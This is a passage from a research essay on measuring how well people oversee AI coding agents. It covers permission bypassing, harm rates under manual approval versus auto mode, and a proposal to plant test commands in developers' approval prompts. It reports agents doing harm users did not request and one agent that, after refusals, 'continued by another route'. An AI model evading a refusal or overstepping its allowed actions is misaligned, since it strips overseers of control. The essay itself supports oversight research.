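The rate also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands. Many of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program, are broad enough to let the agent do almost anything.

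Bypassing permission prompts can be reckless or sensible, depending on what the agent can access. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. The usage figures don't show how many of the sessions with bypassed prompts ran in a sandbox.

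Records of experienced users are hard to interpret too. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

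Interruptions don't directly measure safety. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An overseer who interrupts often may be good at explaining the task but no better than others at noticing danger.

### Comparing harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in sessions where people approved actions with harm in sessions where auto mode checked them. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. An AI model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested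 occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the tester study, this comparison involves real projects, but it is observational because users chose their own mode. Developers who work on live databases may keep manual approval because mistakes there can do serious damage. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if they reviewed commands well. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if people turn on auto mode for long tasks, in which more can go wrong.

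Grading only flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 20 of which contain serious harm, and the safety system flags all 20 in each mode. If it flags 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions in total, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic's article does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

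Researchers could make a fairer comparison by randomly assigning new accounts to start in one mode or the other and grading a random sample of all their sessions. Some users would switch modes, so the researchers should compare people by the mode they were assigned. If serious harm occurred in 0.2% of sessions in one group and 0.1% in the other, they would need to grade about 24,000 sessions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An AI model can do most of the grading.

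### What simulations leave out

Usage records show clicks but not the work around them, which interviews can help describe. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched agents in real time. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had already split their work into small pieces, which kept each run short and made the result easier to check. A simulation that gives everyone the same long run tests whether people can stay alert through it, but not their skill at avoiding such runs.

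Participants in simulations also have to use the agent, whereas people at work can choose to do a task themselves. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 59% do so when it would be faster or easier, and about half do so when they want to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. If they do the tasks that an agent is most likely to get wrong themselves, they prevent mistakes in a way that approval records don't capture.

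How carefully developers review code also depends on the project. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he read and approved every line for serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A single simulated task captures only one of these standards. Several developers also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. Some participants in Dissanayake's simulation took the same shortcut, relying entirely on the supplied checks and handing in defective code.

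Twelve of the 17 people worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 were describing their own habits. People may be more willing to report careful work than careless work. Of the respondents in Salerno and colleagues' study, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, but nobody checked their answers against their clicks.

Knowing the project can make a check much quicker. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so something had gone wrong if the two lines did not alternate. A participant who had never worked with flies would not know to look for this. But the plot would still look plausible if the agent mixed up two ways of numbering video frames, which would put every label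 off by one frame.

This team was testing agents rather than using them for routine research, so it was looking for failures. Passi also worked on the developer interviews, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Overseers at work also have deadlines and other tasks. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another had refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. He could not tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. In most simulations, a block ends the threat and counts as a success, but at work the agent may respond with another approach that the overseer must also judge.

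Overseers may also lack the authority to act on what they notice. One developer in the interviews used an agent that another team had set up, and the developer had not chosen its model. Passi and Singh argue that organizations should specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, and give those people time to do so. Their laboratory cases show how hard it is to check an agent's work, but offer little evidence about how often a lack of authority stops people from intervening.

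People who are careful at one part of the job aren't necessarily careful at another. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant. A simulation of code review should therefore not replace one of command approval, even with the same people.

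### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports can give baggage screeners a scored test while they work. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the software records the answer and gives feedback. *Threat Image Projection*, an archived page from the U.S. Transportation Security Administration, describes this as a daily routine that the agency uses to evaluate officers and plan training.

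Screeners do well on these tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80% to 90%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate on them to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

Such high scores don't mean screeners would catch 88% of real threats. Planted threats are more common than real ones, which alone makes people more willing to raise an alarm. Some planted threats are also easy to recognize as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and 34% appeared to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene. For example, an object might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would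 hide it. This was true of 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag.

The raters had just spent an hour learning about such flaws and knew that every image contained a fake, so a busy screener would probably notice fewer of the flaws. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose. But the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes the reliability and validity of the scores as poorly researched. U.S. screeners' poor results in the 2015 government test are another reason for caution, although that test differed in many ways from the European ones.

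Companies test their staff by sending them fake phishing emails and counting who clicks the link. The result depends heavily on how convincing the email is, so a company can make its staff look vigilant by sending clumsy fakes. Many companies also count how many people report the email. A test of AI oversight should also count reports, because reporting a suspicious command to the security team is a referral and can protect colleagues who would have approved the command.

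### Planting tests in an overseer's own work

A test of oversight at work could occasionally show a developer using a coding agent a dangerous command in place of a harmless one. Developers should agree to this beforehand, knowing that some approval prompts in the coming year will be tests but not which ones. The announcement may make them more suspicious, which researchers could check by comparing how often they refuse ordinary prompts before and after it. If refusals jump and then return to normal within a month, researchers should rely on the results from after that month. People who expect to do badly may decline to take part, so the results would overstate how well the whole workforce performs.

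Managers should not see individual results. A developer who fears compulsory retraining may start refusing anything unusual, which would raise the hit rate and slow down everyone's work.

Changing only the displayed text, as Anthropic's vendor did, keeps an approval harmless, but live work needs a few more safeguards. A developer might choose "don't ask again" and create a real rule allowing the dangerous command, so the software must discard any rule that comes from a test. Someone might also copy the command and run it by hand, so the command should point to a dummy file or a server that the researchers control. When a developer blocks the command, the software should reveal the test immediately, before anyone starts changing passwords or calling colleagues. The security team needs to know about the study for the same reason.

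The planting rate involves a trade-off. The table assumes that a developer answers 100 prompts a day for 250 days a year, that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous before any tests are planted, and that the developer catches about half of the tests.

| Planting rate | Tests per developer per year | How common danger becomes | Margin of error for one developer's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 prompts | 100 | 41 times the natural rate | ±10 points |
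| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | 11 times | ±20 points |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5 | 3 times | ±44 points |

Researchers can't measure an individual's hit rate well without making danger far more common than it really is, but measuring a group's is much easier. With 200 developers, even the lowest planting rate produces 1,000 tests a year, enough to estimate the group's hit rate to within about seven percentage points in the worst case, where each person catches either everything or nothing. Researchers could also randomly assign different planting rates to different teams. If teams with fewer tests caught a smaller share of them, the hit rate for real threats, which are rarer, would probably be lower still.

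The false-alarm rate would come from refusals of ordinary prompts. The software would have to ask developers why they refused, because they often refuse a safe command when they want the agent to try something else.

Choosing realistic threats may be the hardest part of simulating oversight. Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, collected from sessions where employees had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Auto mode's check missed 17% of these cases, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. The two sets contained different kinds of danger, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could be about 9% to 30%. Still, a test made entirely of invented attacks might well be too easy. Real cases, adapted to each developer's project, would be better.

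Developers might still learn to recognize the tests, and they will certainly talk to one another about them. Researchers could check whether developers recognize the tests by also planting harmless commands, written and inserted in the same way as the dangerous ones. If developers refused these decoys much more often than ordinary commands of the same kind, they would be reacting to signs that a command was planted rather than to danger.

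Tests that rely on approval prompts would miss developers who bypass them, and those who still approve each action by hand may be unusually cautious. To include both groups, researchers could plant a bad step in a plan or a defect in finished code. Software would remove the planted error before anyone could merge the code into the product. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls for longer-term studies of people who regularly oversee AI, and this would be one way to run them. The same developers would also complete the simulation, half before the planting began and half after it ended, because either test could teach people to look for threats in the other.
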